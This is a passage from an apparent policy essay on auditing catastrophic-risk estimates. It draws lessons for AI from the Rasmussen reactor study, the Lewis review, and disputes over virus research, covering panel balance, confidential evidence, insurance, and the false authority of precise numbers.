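Developers know their models best, but they usually gain from a low risk estimate. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a clear personal stake to direct the assessment of virus research. Such people can be hard to find in a small field. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead balanced the Lewis panel by including past critics and defenders of the Rasmussen report, along with people who had taken no side. Even so, one member began working for the Commission a month before the panel delivered its findings.

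Balancing a panel's views probably suits AI better than searching for neutral experts, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a developer or campaigned about the risks. But the Lewis panel took a year and reported almost three years after the study came out. AI developers replace their models within months, so a panel would have to be set up and agree on its methods before a dispute began.

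Auditors also need access to confidential evidence. Fouchier could not publish his laboratory's security measures in detail, and an AI developer could not safely publish every way around its safeguards. Some secrecy is harder to defend. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* notes that US health officials approved new virus experiments without telling the public or explaining how they had decided, and that this only became known in 2019. Auditors could see the confidential evidence and publish the range, the disputed inputs and their own dissents. One draft US bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which might provide that access.

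*Dark Speculation* would ask insurance underwriters to price AI disasters. Insurers have a financial incentive to estimate probabilities accurately, since they lose money on claims if they set a probability too low and lose customers if they set it too high. But that incentive weakens for the largest catastrophes, because an insurer can't pay out more than it owns.

Readers can check some parts of an estimate with arithmetic alone. Lipsitch and Inglesby give 2 million as their low estimate of deaths in a pandemic, but their inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of those dying) imply about 17 million. The error doesn't affect their main conclusion, and readers can find it because the inputs are in the paper. By contrast, Lewis and colleagues found that even experts struggled to trace the calculations in the Rasmussen report.

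But an audit cannot supply missing data. Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm had assessed the virus research for the US government, called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017).

### Do numbers lend false authority?

The Rasmussen report is the strongest evidence that a precise estimate can give people too much confidence. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that before the study began, an official named Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" When the report came out, the Commission's press release repeated the one in five billion figure and called the study "realistic". Far more people read the executive summary than the calculations, and the summary did not make the uncertainty clear enough. A vaguer claim that reactors were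 safe might have persuaded fewer people.

But the numbers also made the mistakes easier to find. Lipsitch and Inglesby could challenge Fouchier's factor of 10 because he had written it down instead of just saying that his laboratory was very safe.

Parts of an estimate can be useful even when its total is unreliable. Rasmussen's team had identified minor malfunctions, small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission was neglecting them. Ten weeks after the Commission disowned the overall figure, the Three Mile Island accident began with a minor malfunction. The reactor lost coolant through a stuck valve, and the accident got worse because operators misunderstood what was happening.

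The Commission responded to the Lewis review by telling its staff to indicate the wide uncertainty whenever they compared nuclear risks with other risks, and to send out the Rasmussen report only together with the review. It still supported wider use of the method. AI developers and governments could adopt a similar rule and publish a point figure only with its range and the main dissent.

Sometimes even a range would be misleading. Where data are inadequate, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to state the limits of their knowledge, with bounds if possible, and not to put numbers on what they could not quantify. For the virology model, analysts might publish the results of laboratory trials and an upper bound on the number of capable attackers, but give no figure for the chance that any of them would try. The minister would then have to choose that figure and defend it in public.
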